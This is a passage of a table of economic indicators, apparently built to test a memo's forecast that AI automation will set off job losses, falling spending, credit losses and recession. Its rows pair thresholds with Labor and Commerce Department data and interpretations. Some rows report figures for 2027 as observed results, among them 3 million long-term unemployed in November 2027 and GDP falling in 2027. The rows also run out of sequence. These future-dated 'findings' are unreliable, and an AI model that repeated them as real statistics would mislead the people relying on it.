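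| 3. No comparable pay | At least 3 million people have been unemployed for 27 weeks or more in November 2027 (Labor Department) | About 1.9 million in November 2026 | Many laid-off people are not finding work, though a recession could also explain it | Most are finding work, perhaps for much less pay; check the survey of displaced workers |
| 4. Spending falls | Real GDP falls in the first and second quarters of 2027, while investment in information-processing equipment grows (Commerce Department, late July 2027) | GDP growing at 4.3% a year in the third quarter of 2026 | A recession has begun on the memo's schedule, and a collapse in AI investment did not cause it | If GDP grows, mid-2028 becomes much less likely; if GDP and investment both fall, suspect an AI bust |
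| 2 to 4. Connection | If office industries lose at least 2% of their jobs in the year to June 2027, then by March 2028 sales tax receipts are at least 1% lower for each extra 1% of office jobs a state has lost (Labor Department, Census Bureau) | Not yet testable: national jobless claims are near a record low | Lost wages are reducing spending about as the memo describes | Savings, benefits or new jobs are absorbing the shock, or fear is affecting every state equally |
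| 5. More automation | In the first year of any recession that starts by mid-2027, total pay falls by at least $1.14 for each dollar of lost GDP, both adjusted for inflation (Commerce Department) | Not yet testable: GDP is growing | Payroll cuts are deep enough for a spiral, though better AI may have caused some of them directly | The loop is probably dying out, even if AI started the recession |
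| 6. Losses at lenders | Funds that hold the Zendesk loan value it at 85 cents on the dollar or less in their reports for September 2027; void if Zendesk has repaid it | Take the starting value from the December 2026 reports; ServiceNow's shares, an early sign, fell 38% in 14 trading days | AI is hurting software lenders, but the loss still has to reach insurers | The credit crisis is late, and a recession would need another way to spread |
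| 7. Late government help | If unemployment averages at least 5.5% for three months by December 2027, Congress passes no new aid for laid-off workers in the next six months | 4.0% in November 2026 | A major brake on the loop is missing | Congress has acted; compare the aid with the income workers have lost |
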